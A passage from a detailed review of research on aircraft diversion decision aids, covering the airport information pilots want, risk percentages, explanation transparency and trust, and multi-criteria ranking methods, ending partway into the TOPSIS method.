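The pilots in Ho's study wanted reports of braking action alongside the runway's length. Paul and colleagues' prototype calculated the stop margin for six runway conditions, taking the failure into account. With these margins, a pilot can see whether a runway would still be long enough if it were wetter than reported.

They also asked about runway lighting, which helps a crew find the runway at night or in fog. If some of the lights are out, the approach may require better visibility. Crews learn about these outages from NOTAMs, official notices of temporary changes such as closed runways and equipment out of service. The three pilots who tried *LeRAAT* wanted more information on NOTAMs and runway directions.

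Schmitz and Buch's second case shows how pilots can forget or misremember facts about an airport. On a flight from Bilbao to Dublin, the slats, movable panels on the front of the wings, jammed shortly before the approach. This increased fuel consumption and landing distance. Building work had shortened Dublin's southern runway, and the northern one offered only a CAT I approach, which was little use in the fog. Only two pilots remembered the building work, although the notice was in the briefing package. Another pilot ruled out Shannon because he wrongly remembered its runway as too short.

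The display should also name the type of approach available at each airport, even if the aid rates it acceptable, because pilots may judge it differently. Ten of the 14 pilots in Paul and colleagues' study wanted a better way to filter airports by approach procedure. One of Schmitz and Buch's pilots rejected an airport because it offered only an approach based on a radio beacon, which is less precise than an instrument landing system. Others would accept that approach if the weather was good enough and the autopilot was working.

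Ho's pilots also asked for terrain, and five of Paul and colleagues' pilots wanted it on the map. High ground particularly matters if the aircraft may have to go around and cannot climb well. After the hydraulic failure on the way to Vigo, the crew could lower the landing gear but not raise it again, so it would add drag throughout a second attempt. One pilot ruled out Bilbao because of the gear, the runway length and the surrounding hills. He needed to know how steeply the aircraft could climb with its gear down, as well as the terrain heights.

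### Fuel and landing weight

The briefings in the 2014 experiment said only that the aircraft had sufficient fuel, but the pilots wanted the approximate fuel and weight at landing for each option. The pilots who worked with Niermann and colleagues always asked first for fuel on board and remaining flying time. The application therefore displays both permanently, although the cockpit already shows them elsewhere. Both are current values, but comparing airports requires the fuel left on arrival at each one.

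Landing weight matters because a heavier aircraft has to land faster and needs more runway. Soon after take-off, an aircraft may also exceed its maximum landing weight. This was a realistic concern in three of the 2014 cases, in which the flight had just left Denver with most of its fuel on board.

Pilots need to see the landing weight and remaining fuel for each airport to judge whether a more distant one is worth flying to. If the aircraft burns 2,400 kilograms of fuel an hour, flying for another half hour makes it 1,200 kilograms lighter at landing but leaves 1,200 kilograms less fuel for a second attempt.

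### What a figure includes

A display can mislead pilots even when all these values are correct. In *Beyond Recommendations*, 17 of the 32 pilots asked what exactly the system took into account. They wanted to know whether the time to an airport included the approach, whether the fuel at the destination included the final reserve, and whether the stop margin allowed for a technical failure. Far fewer asked how the system worked. Three asked why it recommended a particular airport, four asked how it weighted the criteria, and four asked why it highlighted certain information.

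Suppose an aircraft will land with 3,000 kilograms of fuel and burns 2,400 kilograms an hour. The display could correctly show either 75 minutes, which is how long all the fuel would last, or 45 minutes, which leaves out a final reserve of 30 minutes (1,200 kilograms). A pilot who thinks all 75 minutes are available for planning is counting on half an hour that the crew must not plan to use. If the display shows 45 minutes and the pilot thinks that includes the reserve, they will think only 15 minutes are available and may reject a suitable airport.

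The same problem arose when Schmitz and Buch asked pilots how much flying time they would want left on reaching an airport. Five pilots said 45 minutes, but the questionnaire did not specify whether to count the final reserve, so they may have meant 45 usable minutes or only 15. An aid that used their answer as a warning threshold could be wrong by half an hour.

The minutes of fuel left also depend on the assumed fuel consumption. If the landing gear is stuck down and the same aircraft burns 3,600 kilograms an hour, its 3,000 kilograms last 50 minutes. Setting aside the same 1,200 kilograms leaves 30 minutes. The crew of Hapag-Lloyd Flight 3378 relied on a fuel prediction that did not include the extra fuel burned with the gear down.

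Stop margins are just as ambiguous. In the Dublin case, most pilots calculated the landing distance without reverse thrust, which uses the engines to slow the aircraft, but two included it. The pilots also interpreted the runway condition differently and added their own safety margins. As a result, they disagreed about whether a runway was long enough.

Short labels could settle most of these questions. The values in this table are invented.

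| Figure | What pilots may ask | A label that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Flying time | Does it include the approach? | 31 min to touchdown, including approach |
| Fuel | Does it include the final reserve? | 3,000 kg at landing, 45 min above 30 min reserve |
| Stop margin | Does it allow for the failure and the wet runway? | 420 m with flaps jammed, wet runway, no reverse thrust |
| Crosswind | Does it include gusts, and what is the limit today? | 15 kt, gusts 19, limit 15 with rudder jammed |

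DLR's newer tools already provide some of this. In *DLR Project NICo*, González Cabeza, Petersen and colleagues gave seven crews a tablet application in an A320 simulator and jammed the flaps shortly after take-off. The application recalculated the landing speed, landing distance and fuel consumption, and a status page explained how the failure affected the figures. Pilots could enter a different runway condition or wind and choose whether to count on reverse thrust. All the pilots called the pages intuitive, but the researchers did not report testing whether the pilots knew what each figure included.

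Niermann and colleagues' application lets pilots check the source and age of any information and warns them when the source is not certified for aviation. In the application's most urgent mode, the flying time also includes the manoeuvres needed to descend from the current altitude and prepare the aircraft for landing.

The Munich numbers do not prove that pilots have little interest in how an aid works, because they come from remarks that pilots made mostly while using the system, after a detailed introduction that may already have answered some of their questions. But over half the pilots still had to ask what the system's evaluations covered, which is more striking given that introduction.

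### Medical, maintenance and airline facilities

The display in the 2014 experiment rated each airport on five kinds of facility: medical care, maintenance, support from the pilot's airline, passenger services and refuelling. Each rating was meant to express how likely the airport was to meet that need, from excellent (100%) through good (80%), fair (50%) and poor (25%) to unavailable (0%).

Such grades are quick to read but can hide important details. According to the pilots' training document, a good medical rating meant there were staff at the airport and hospitals nearby, but these were open only during business hours. A fair rating meant the nearest hospital was half an hour away. Taken literally, these definitions mean that a flight landing at three in the morning might be better off at an airport rated fair. "Hospital 12 minutes by road, open all night" would be more useful than either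 grade. Niermann and colleagues found the travel time to the hospital particularly important, because an airport close to a hospital can save the patient time after landing.

Without such facts, pilots rely on assumptions. Before the Munich study, four pilots discussed a case in which a passenger has a heart attack between Tenerife and mainland Europe. They would have gone to Faro or back to Tenerife rather than to Casablanca, partly because they expected medical care to be worse in Casablanca. In the study, 31 of 32 pilots chose Casablanca, which was about ten minutes closer than Faro. Some, especially those who had flown in the region, said that many colleagues were reluctant to land in Africa but that this reluctance was unwarranted in this case.

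Concerns about maintenance also influenced which airports one of Schmitz and Buch's pilots asked about. He knew of a diversion to Kavala, in Greece, where a lack of facilities had made the repair very laborious. He suspected that the airports on Spain's northern coast were no better equipped, so he asked only about better-known ones.

A hangar is of limited use if nobody there can work on the aircraft. Ho's pilots wanted to see more easily which facilities each airline had at an airport. Paul and colleagues' pilots asked for similarly specific filters for maintenance and ground handling, and also for a medical care filter. Niermann and colleagues' application shows a yes or no for maintenance and refuelling, and a five-point rating for medical care and passenger handling. A yes or no is enough only if it refers to the crew's own airline and aircraft.

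How much space these facilities deserve depends on the emergency. None of the pilots in Schmitz and Buch's study considered the flight to Vigo urgent, and they took maintenance and passenger handling into account. These were secondary at Dublin, where fuel was short.

### Hard facts and soft factors

Pilots disagree about how far an aid should go beyond measurable facts. One pilot in the Munich study wanted it to stick to things like wind and fuel. This pilot thought the crew should consider the airline's wishes and their own familiarity with an airport, and that including these in the aid would be "a bit like taking the decision away". Another wanted the aid to assess how serious the emergency was and to recognise when a landing was acceptable "even if I am now busting a limit".

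These two pilots were partly talking about different things, because assessing how serious an emergency is takes judgement, while the airline's preferred airport is a fact the airline can supply. Both pilots who tried out the Munich study beforehand asked for this preference when the destination was closed, so the researchers prepared an answer of Hanover, Berlin or Düsseldorf. But Hanover was already filling up with other diverted flights. If the display lists the preference separately and names the airline as its source, pilots can use it while keeping in mind that it may not account for traffic.

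Niermann and colleagues' application counts the crew's familiarity with an airport when selecting airports, along with whether the captain would have to be at the controls for the landing. One reason to do so is that a crew that knows an airport has less to look up. But according to DLR's *Hawkeye*, which describes the project now developing the application further, crews short of time or information often choose nearby or familiar airports even when there may be better ones. An aid that favours familiar airports could strengthen this habit, and pilots might then count familiarity a second time themselves. Showing familiarity as a separate line would avoid that.

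The application normally suggests only airports that meet the limits set by the manufacturer, the regulator and the airline. If no airport meets them all, it suggests the airports with the lowest risk and tells the crew that these airports exceed the limits. The crew then decides which limit to break. This gives the second Munich pilot a warning and some options, but not the assessment of the emergency that the pilot wanted.

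Even a display of hard facts contains judgements. In the closed-destination case, several airports reported braking action as "medium to good", meaning that their runways were slightly wet. Pilots who saw the plain report thought it was not critical or did not mention it. When the aid highlighted it in red, many found the colour hard to ignore, although they still thought the braking action was fine. One of them, the pilot who had wanted only hard facts, said the red had made Hanover look more attractive. If the aid had shown the threshold that triggered the red, pilots could at least have seen that they disagreed with its limit, not with its information about the runway.

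## Risk figures and reasons for a recommendation

Pilots can have all the relevant facts about an airport and still give one of them too much weight. When NASA tested the ELP in a full-motion simulator in 2010, several crews flew damaged aircraft to a very long runway in blowing snow, and almost all of them crashed fatally. NASA's researchers later added the planner's risk estimate, and then its reasons, to the display to see how pilots would respond.

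### The long runway at Colorado Springs

Meuleau and colleagues recruited five crews of current or recently retired airline pilots for two days each. Each crew flew 16 runs that started in cruise. After one to three minutes, the aircraft suffered damage to its left wing or to one of the stabilisers, the fixed surfaces of the tail. Control software that adapts to damage steadied the aircraft, and the crew had to choose a runway and fly there.

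The researchers compared three aids. The simplest grouped nearby airports by runway length. The second ranked runways by risk, but it ignored the weather on the way and offered no route. The third was the full ELP. In mild weather, the ELP made no measurable difference, because the best choice was usually a large nearby airport that pilots found easily. In bad weather, pilots had to look through many airports, and a few of the hardest decisions took more than 20 minutes with the simplest aid, compared with four or five minutes with the ELP.

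But crews did not always follow the ranking. Several chose the 13,000-foot runway at Colorado Springs, which the planner had ranked low. Visibility there was one mile, and a strong wind blew at 70 degrees to the runway. Almost every crew that tried to land there lost control and crashed. The top-ranked runway was only 7,000 feet long, but it had good visibility and a strong, direct headwind. The crews that chose it generally landed successfully.

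The crews had reason to want a long runway, because two of the three kinds of damage forced them to land much faster than usual, and a faster aircraft needs more room to stop. But runway beyond what the aircraft needs adds little. Suppose a damaged aircraft has to land at 180 knots, and the wind is 30 knots at both airports. On the shorter runway, the wind is a direct headwind and cuts the groundspeed to 150 knots. By the ELP's rule of thumb of 40 feet per knot, the aircraft then needs 6,000 feet, which leaves 1,000 to spare. At Colorado Springs, the headwind is only 10 knots, so the aircraft needs 6,800 feet and has 6,200 to spare. But it also faces a 28-knot crosswind, and the extra runway won't help if the crew loses control before touching down.

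Meuleau and colleagues concluded that pilots should learn to favour good wind and weather over long runways in an emergency. Ho and colleagues focused instead on the display. The ELP's two-letter codes identified a risk but not how serious it was. The ELP listed the options in order of risk, but pilots couldn't tell whether the fifth was slightly more dangerous than the first or many times more. Ho and colleagues reasoned that pilots might have avoided the worst runways if they had known how high the risk was.

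This is plausible, but the 2010 experiment could not test it, because no crew saw a risk figure. Meuleau and colleagues do not report which aid the crews were using when they chose Colorado Springs. The simplest aid may itself have drawn attention to runway length. The researchers considered many of their results anecdotal because they had only five crews, who became familiar with the scenarios and grew tired on the second afternoon.

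The planner's estimates also needed work. After watching the crews, Meuleau and colleagues decided that the risk model should give more weight to groundspeed at touchdown, because tyres can burst at high speed, and to crosswinds and gusts when the rudder is damaged. The model also ignored rough terrain near the approach, which the pilots had considered. A percentage on the screen would have included these errors without revealing them.

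### Three versions of the same advice

Ho and colleagues ran the 2014 experiment with slides instead of a simulator. Each of the 12 pilots worked through the six cases around Denver with no time limit, using each version of the display for two cases. The aircraft handled normally in all six, so the experiment did not recreate the situation in which the 2010 crews had crashed.

The first version showed only facts, such as the weather, the runway and the airport's facilities. The second added the risk statement, coloured on a five-step scale. A 90% or higher chance of success was rated excellent, 76–89% good, 56–75% fair, 41–55% poor, and anything lower unacceptable. The third version added reasons. It rated the route, the approach and the runway separately on the same scale and explained each rating in a sentence, for example that the crosswind was too high for a safe landing.

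The slides listed five runways in random order so that pilots could not copy the planner's ranking. The pilots first rated the safety of each runway on the five-step scale, ignoring the reason for the diversion and the airport's facilities. Then they ranked the runways from best to worst using everything they knew.

In the three cases where the destination had become unusable, the pilot and the planner had the same relevant information. In the other three, only the pilot knew about the medical or technical problem behind the diversion. A good explanation should make pilots agree more with the planner in the first three cases but not in the others.

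### Trust and agreement about safety

After using each version, pilots rated seven statements about trust, such as whether they would feel comfortable relying on the planner in future. Average trust rose when the percentage was added and again when the reasons were added, but only the difference between the facts alone and the version with reasons was statistically significant. The experiment therefore doesn't show that adding the percentage alone raised trust, or that adding the reasons raised it further. *Shaping Trust Through Transparent Design* (Lyons, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) cites the 2016 publication of this experiment as evidence that pilots trust the planner most when they see its reasons.

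The pilots' ratings of the planner's transparency did not differ significantly between the three versions. Ho and colleagues thought this was because they had asked for the ratings before the pilots had seen all three. Pilots who rated the planner as more transparent tended to trust it more, with a correlation of 0.48.

Higher trust is not necessarily an improvement. In the US Army Research Laboratory report *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) point out that a transparent display should lower an operator's trust in an unreliable aid. They want operators to accept the aid's advice when it is right and override it when it is wrong. A trust score can't show whether operators do both, because it also rises if they accept everything.

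Agreement about safety rose as well. Ho and colleagues measured it with kappa, a score that is 0 when two sets of ratings match only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they match completely. Again, only the difference between the facts alone and the version with reasons was significant. But the risk statement's colour showed the planner's rating on the same scale that the pilots used, so a pilot could agree more often by copying it.

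Even so, average kappa did not exceed 0.4 with any version. The pilots found it hard to set aside their preferences for certain airports, and some used their own scale. They also tended to rate runways as safer than the planner did. If a planner rates a runway "poor" and a pilot considers the landing routine, their assessments of the weather and runway may match, with only the threshold for acceptable risk differing.

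The display had no significant effect on workload, though average workload was lowest with the risk statement alone. Ho and colleagues suggested that this was because some pilots relied on the number and looked less closely at everything else. Pilots felt about equally confident with all three versions, and their confidence did not fall when the planner lacked relevant information, so it would have been a poor sign that the advice was sound.

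All 12 participants preferred the version with reasons. One said it had helped him notice something he would otherwise have missed, and another said, "I realized I missed the reasoning when I didn't have it." They still wanted the display to make the main reason for the planner's choice clearer.

### When the pilot knew more than the planner

Ho and colleagues compared each pilot's ranking with the planner's using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With five options and the usual formula, swapping the top two gives 0.9. Moving the planner's last choice to the top and leaving the other four in order gives 0. A pilot who made that single change, perhaps because only one airport had a hospital nearby, would therefore seem to have ignored the planner's ranking.

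The researchers also combined all the pilots' rankings into a consensus for each case and compared each pilot with that.

| Comparison | Facts only | Risk statement added | Reasons added |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the planner, same information | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| With the planner, pilot knew more | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| With other pilots, same information | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| With other pilots, pilot knew more | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.48 |

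When the pilots and the planner had the same information, the risk statement moved the pilots' rankings closer to the planner's. Adding reasons did not bring them any closer. A designer would hope for this pattern, but it was not statistically significant. Across all versions, pilots agreed with the planner significantly less when they had more information than the planner, so they used at least some of the extra information.

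The rise from 0.20 to 0.42 in the cases where the planner lacked relevant information is worrying, because the reasons could not have made its ranking any more suitable for these emergencies. Ho and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have been too convincing and led to overreliance, with pilots agreeing with the planner when they should have disagreed.

The last row of the table fits this suggestion, because the pilots' rankings also moved further from the consensus when they saw reasons. Both changes would follow if the explanation persuaded some pilots but not others. But the pilots may also have disagreed about how much the extra information mattered, as several said in their interviews.

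The evidence is too weak to decide between these explanations. The display had no significant effect on agreement in these cases, and each figure is based on an average of only 12 rankings. The three emergencies also differed, and with so few pilots, the mix of cases seen with each version could have affected the result. The consensus includes the pilot's own ranking, so it is not an independent standard.

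Every sentence in the explanation could be correct, and the explanation could still leave out what mattered most. "Runway: excellent" is true of a long, dry runway whether or not there is a hospital nearby. A list of reasons can look complete to a pilot who does not remember what the planner leaves out. The training did cover these omissions, and each case began with an alert that gave the reason for the diversion. A line beside the ranking, such as "medical care not considered", would remind pilots as they read it.

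### How to read a 34% chance of landing

The risk statement is also easy to misunderstand. It gave the chance of being able to "successfully complete the approach and landing under current conditions" but did not specify that this meant on the first attempt. Only the training kept pilots from reading 34% as a 66% chance of a crash.

Even a pilot who understands the 34% figure needs to know how many attempts the fuel allows. Attempts are rarely independent, so the benefit of a second one depends on the weather. If fog hides the runway the first time, it will probably still be there ten minutes later, and the overall chance of landing may be little better than 34%. If the problem is a passing shower, waiting could raise the chance considerably. For comparison, if each attempt had an independent 34% chance, the overall chance would be 56% with fuel for two attempts and 71% with fuel for three.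 A more useful statement might be "1 in 3 chance of landing at the first attempt, low cloud, fuel for one more".

The labels may also mislead. The scale labeled an 80% chance of success "good", although one approach in five would fail. Those odds might be good for a damaged aircraft in a storm, but they would be alarming for a healthy aircraft on a clear day.

Not every failure that the planner counts leads to a go-around. In the 2009 risk model, a runway that is too short and a ceiling that is too low could both give a factor of 0.83. If the ceiling is too low, a crew that can't see the runway climbs away, but if the runway is too short, the crew may land normally and run off the end. Calling the remaining 17% the chance of a go-around is accurate for the low ceiling but dangerously wrong for the short runway. The best argument for giving reasons along with the figure is that they show what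 kind of failure to expect.

The reasons can also be too simple. According to the training document from the 2014 experiment, bad weather alone does not make an approach unacceptable, but bad weather combined with poor visibility does. An accurate explanation would have to mention both, because one that mentions only the visibility implies that the approach would remain unacceptable even if the weather improved.

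Neither the 2010 nor the 2014 experiment checked whether approaches given a 34% chance of success succeed about a third of the time. Meuleau and colleagues said that if they repeated the work, they would first have pilots fly many approaches in different conditions and use the results to correct the risk model. Without such a check, a pilot has more reason to trust the order of the ratings, such as 80% being safer than 40%, than the percentages themselves.

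### Six aircraft at once

Sadler and colleagues tested the same three versions under time pressure, with 12 airline pilots acting as ground operators using the ACFP. Each pilot completed six scenarios and had to divert six aircraft in each, for a total of 36 diversions per pilot. They made the decisions alone, without talking to the pilots on board or to controllers. The ACFP recommended one runway for each aircraft, and the operator could ask it to evaluate others.

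In every scenario, three of the aircraft were low-risk, meaning their best option had at least an 80% chance of success. The other three were high-risk, and their best option had a 40–65% chance. The planner always recommended the runway it calculated to be best. The experiment therefore shows how operators treat an aid that is working as designed, but not whether they would notice a bad recommendation.

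Trust was again highest when pilots saw the reasons and lowest when they saw only the facts. But Lyons and colleagues, who analysed the same experiment, found that pilots tended to trust the facts-only version less if they had already seen the risk statement or the reasons. Some of the difference may therefore reflect disappointment at losing information rather than the effect of having it.

The system logs are more informative because they recorded what pilots did. Sadler and colleagues counted how often pilots verified a recommendation by opening the airport's weather broadcast or the approach chart. Pilots did so for 62–65% of the aircraft when they saw only the facts. With the risk statement or the reasons, the rate fell to 28–34% for low-risk aircraft and 41–44% for high-risk ones. The drop was significant, but the difference between low and high risk was not.

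The logs also showed how often pilots explored other airports, and how many of the 12 accepted every recommendation.

| Measure | Facts only | Risk statement added | Reasons added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explored other airports, low risk | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| Explored other airports, high risk | 73% | 76% | 78% |
| Pilots who accepted every recommendation, low risk | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Pilots who accepted every recommendation, high risk | 5 | 6 | 2 |

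With the facts alone, pilots could look up the weather and runway data behind the planner's estimates, but they searched equally often for low-risk and high-risk aircraft. Once they saw the percentage, they searched about half as often for low-risk aircraft and as often as before for high-risk ones. The percentage therefore helped them decide which aircraft to spend their limited time on.

Adding reasons to the risk statement had almost no further effect on how often pilots verified and explored. The percentage alone would be enough if a designer only wanted to reduce checking when risk is low.

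It is less clear that reduced checking is desirable. It saves time when the planner is right, but if the planner were using an old weather report, an operator who saw "95%" and didn't open the current broadcast would miss the error. The experiment included no such error, so it could not measure how often this would happen.

For high-risk aircraft, the pilots seemed to believe the risk estimate but doubt that the planner had found the best runway. They verified the recommendation less often than when they had the facts alone, but still looked for alternatives about three-quarters of the time. Sadler and colleagues called for more research into why. One simple explanation is that pilots had more to gain from looking. No alternative can improve on a runway with a 95% chance of success by more than five percentage points, but if the chance is 45%, another airport could in theory more than double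 it.

The pilots may also have confused the risk of the landing with the chance that the recommendation was wrong. A runway with a 45% chance of a safe landing is certain to be the best choice if every other runway is known to be worse. When two runways are both above 90%, it may be uncertain which is better.

People respond to low confidence much as these pilots responded to high risk. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes an experiment in which 131 students chose vehicles for missions using an aid that was right 75% of the time. Some of the students also saw the advice labelled "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When confidence was lower, they rejected more advice, both bad and good, and took longer to decide. Overall, the label did not make them more accurate. The article also describes a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter of pilots dealing with icing in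 flight. Up-to-date information about the aid's confidence made the pilots less likely to rely on it too much, but many made it a rule to reject low-confidence advice, even though it was sometimes correct.

A diversion display could reduce this confusion by showing the next-best option beside the recommendation. "Pueblo 45%, next best Cheyenne 38%" would show that the situation is bad and that the planner found no better option. The reasons given in the experiment explained why a runway was risky, but not why it was better than the others. In his interview, one pilot suggested that the ACFP should make decisions differently, but the method he described was almost exactly the one it already used.

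In the end, pilots accepted 79–95% of recommendations for low-risk aircraft and 73–86% for high-risk ones, a significant difference. According to the paper's abstract, acceptance increased with transparency, and its conclusion describes a significant effect, but the effect was not significant in the statistical test. When shown only the facts, pilots rejected about 21% of recommendations at both levels of risk.

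For high-risk aircraft, six pilots accepted every recommendation with the risk statement alone, but only two did with the reasons, a difference that does not appear in the averages. Perhaps the reasons gave pilots something specific to disagree with, such as a crosswind they thought they could handle. That would be the opposite of the overreliance that Ho and colleagues feared. But Sadler and colleagues did not test this difference separately, and rejecting a recommendation meant choosing a runway that the planner rated as riskier.

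### The time it takes to read reasons

Sadler and colleagues describe a three-level model of transparency, from Chen and colleagues, that allows a display to leave out the reasons for a recommendation when pilots don't have time to read them. The first level covers the aid's current state, goals and proposed action. The second covers its reasoning and the constraints it considered, and the third covers the expected outcome, including the chance of success or failure and how uncertain the prediction is.

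For an urgent diversion, advice that gives only the recommendation (the first level) and the risk (the third) could be as short as "Cheyenne, runway 27, 85%". The experiment by Sadler and colleagues roughly tests whether that is enough, because comparing its last two versions shows the effect of adding reasons (the second level). The reasons made little difference to how often pilots checked the advice, and their effect on acceptance was unclear. This supports showing the recommendation and the risk first when a decision is urgent, with the reasons available on request.

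The results do not show that giving reasons slows pilots down. Sadler and colleagues did not report how long the decisions took, and Ho and colleagues set no time limit. In the 2014 experiment, average workload was higher with the reasons than with the risk statement alone, but the display had no significant effect overall.

Experiments with students suggest that more information can even save time. In the 2024 experiment, participants had up to 25 seconds for each decision. In half of the trials, the display also explained how the aid had made its calculations and what outcomes it predicted. This made the participants faster and more accurate, and they found the task less demanding, possibly because they no longer had to work out what the aid had already calculated. But the display added the reasoning and predicted outcomes together, so we can't tell from this experiment which of them helped.

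In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft used the same kind of task to study time pressure. Participants used the aid less accurately when they had 12 seconds to decide instead of 25. Greater transparency improved accuracy without slowing participants down, but also made them more inclined to agree with the aid. Most of the improvement came from accepting more good advice rather than rejecting more bad advice.

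*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) describes two later studies with this task, in which a more detailed display made decisions faster but not more accurate. When participants could choose how much to see, they asked for the extra detail on 41% of missions, more often when a mission seemed difficult. Having the choice did not improve their decisions, which weakens the case for showing reasons only on request. But when Tatasciore and colleagues combined the results of their experiments so far, greater transparency made people both faster and more accurate.

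These tasks were much simpler than a diversion. The students repeatedly compared two vehicles on a few numbers, whereas a pilot may use a diversion aid once in several years, with an alarm sounding and a first officer asking for a decision. The students' results weaken the assumption that reasons necessarily slow decisions, but they don't show how many sentences a crew could read with smoke in the cockpit.

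## Ranking the airports and setting the weights

A risk estimate can settle a diversion when one runway is clearly safer than the rest. Often, though, several airports are safe enough but differ in how soon the aircraft can land, how far away the hospital is and how much the landing will cost the airline. Before software can rank them, someone has to decide how many minutes of extra flying a better hospital is worth. Every ranking depends on such weights, even if the display doesn't show them.

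### Adding up the factors

The simplest ranking method is the weighted sum. The aid converts each fact about an airport into a score from 0 to 1, multiplies each score by its factor weight, and adds up the results:

V = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores, and w₁ to wₙ are the weights, which add up to 1. One tool that Paul and colleagues review, a 2006 planner for aircraft that have lost all thrust, used this method with eight parameters, including runway dimensions, distance and wind.

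Suppose a passenger falls ill and three airports are within reach. The scores are invented, and 1.0 is always best.

| Airport | Time | Stop margin | Weather | Medical care | Total, equal weights | Total, urgent medical weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.675 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

Any of the three airports can come first, depending on the weights. With equal weights of 0.25, C leads. For an urgent medical case, the aid might use weights of 0.6 for time, 0.1 for stop margin, 0.1 for weather and 0.2 for medical care. Airport A then gets 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.72, and the order reverses. If time and stop margin each counted for half, B would lead with 0.70 against 0.65 for A and C.

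Calculating the scores involves choices too. A common way to convert a value x into a score is (x − min) / (max − min), where min and max are the lowest and highest values on the list. For time, the aid reverses the scale because less is better. If the list holds two airports, 20 and 40 minutes away, they score 1 and 0. If the list also includes a third airport 120 minutes away, which nobody would choose, the first two score 1 and 0.8, and the gap between them shrinks by four-fifths.

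Pilots noticed this effect in Paul and colleagues' prototype, which had a comparison view with bars showing how much better or worse each airport was than a reference airport the pilot had picked. The prototype scaled the bars for each factor to the largest value. Four of the 14 pilots said this made the bars harder to interpret, and one wanted to remove airports no longer under consideration so that the bars would rescale. Most found the view very complex and thought it would take practice to use.

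### Showing why one airport leads

If the display shows only "A 0.72, B 0.63, C 0.57", a pilot who expected C to rank first because it has the best medical care can't tell why it doesn't. The aid can explain this by showing how much each factor contributes to the gap between two airports. In the urgent case, A scores 0.42 more than C on time. C scores 0.16 more on medical care, 0.07 more on stop margin and 0.04 more on weather, a total of 0.27, so A leads by 0.15.

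Pilots don't think in hundredths of a point, so the explanation should use the facts behind the scores. Say that A is 15 minutes away with a hospital 40 minutes by road, and C is 35 minutes away with a hospital 5 minutes by road. The display could then read:

"Airport A ranks first because the aircraft can land there 20 minutes sooner than at Airport C. Time makes up 60% of the weighting under the urgent medical setting. Airport C has better medical care, better weather and a larger stopping margin, and would rank first if time made up less than 49%."

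The 49% comes from lowering the weight for time while keeping the other three weights in proportion. Pilots can use it to judge how firm the recommendation is. A pilot who would give time a weight of 55% can accept A without further thought, but one who would give it 40% has good reason to choose C.

With the facts in view, the pilot can also see that C is faster for this patient, which the weights don't show. The patient would reach a hospital after 40 minutes by way of C and after 55 minutes by way of A. The weighted sum went wrong because it counted flying time and medical care separately, when what matters is the total time to treatment. Lowering the weight for time would put C first in this case, but a better remedy is to replace the two factors with one, minutes to treatment. NASA's setting for medical emergencies also kept the two factors separate, giving extra weight to both arrival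 time and distance to medical facilities.

### Limits and surplus

In a weighted sum, a good score on one factor can make up for a bad score on another. Suppose the runway at A is too short to stop on, and its score for stop margin drops from 0.3 to 0. With the urgent medical weights, A still leads with 0.69. Djartov (2025), in *Interpretable AI-Enhanced Multi-Criteria Decision-Making for Time-Critical Emergency Applications*, considers this a serious weakness for choosing airports, where some factors have safety limits. The ELP's risk model is less exposed to this weakness because it multiplies chances of success, so a factor near zero pulls the whole product down, however good the rest are.

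Another remedy is to penalise a shortfall more than the aid rewards a surplus. For a factor with a required value L, where more is better, the score could be:

- a × (x − L) if x is at least L
- −b × (L − x) if x is below L, with b larger than a

Suppose the required stop margin is 200 metres, a is 1 point per 100 metres and b is 5 points per 100 metres. A runway with a margin of 700 metres gains 5 points, and one with a margin of 100 metres loses 5. A shortfall of 100 metres therefore loses as many points as a surplus of 500 metres gains.

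For safety factors, Djartov effectively sets a to zero. Once a runway is long enough, extra length earns nothing. This would also keep a ranking from sharing some pilots' preference for long runways. In his worked example, every safety factor has a hard limit, and all except the stop margin also have a soft threshold, where the penalty starts. The threshold and the limit are 1,600 and 800 metres for visibility, 10 and 38 knots for crosswind, and 1,500 and 300 kilograms for the fuel margin. A crosswind of 15 knots is 5 knots over the threshold. A crosswind of 40 knots is 30 over and also breaks the hard limit. The total, for which lower is better, is:

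Score = N(shortfalls) + number of hard limits broken + N(preferences)

N rescales each sum to a value between 0 and 1 across the airports on the list. The preferences are factors without a limit, such as the distance to the planned destination and to the airline's hub.

The formula can rank an airport that breaks a limit above one that breaks none, although Djartov writes that this structure guarantees the opposite. A distant airport that breaks no hard limit might get 0.3 for its shortfalls and 1.0 for its preferences, for a total of 1.3. A nearby airport whose runway is slightly too short might get 0.1 for the shortfall, 1 for the broken limit and 0 for preferences, for a total of 1.1. Lower scores rank higher, so the airport with the inadequate runway comes out ahead. Adding two points per broken limit instead of one would prevent this. Penalties built by hand need this kind of checking.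 Djartov also counts four broken limits in the worked example for an airport that breaks five.

An earlier version of his score multiplied the sum of the shortfalls by one plus the number of limits broken. Two shortfalls of 0.1 therefore gave a penalty of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, while a single shortfall of 0.2 gave 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The idea comes from the Swiss cheese model of accidents, in which several small failures line up and cause a disaster.

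Removing every airport that breaks a limit and ranking the rest is easy to explain, and it works as long as some airports remain. In a bad enough emergency, every airport within reach may break a limit, and the crew would get an empty list. A score that penalizes broken limits still ranks the airports in that case. The display then has to name the broken limits next to each airport, because the top position alone would suggest that nothing is wrong.

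### Distance from the best and worst case

Paul and colleagues' prototype ranks airports using TOPSIS (Technique for Order Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution). This method compares each airport with two imaginary ones, an ideal airport with the best value on the list for every factor and a worst airport with the worst values. A good choice is close to the ideal airport and far from the worst one.

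The calculation has four steps. The aid first divides each value by the root of the sum of squares for that factor, which makes minutes and metres comparable:

rᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ / √(x₁ⱼ² + x₂ⱼ² + … + xₘⱼ²)

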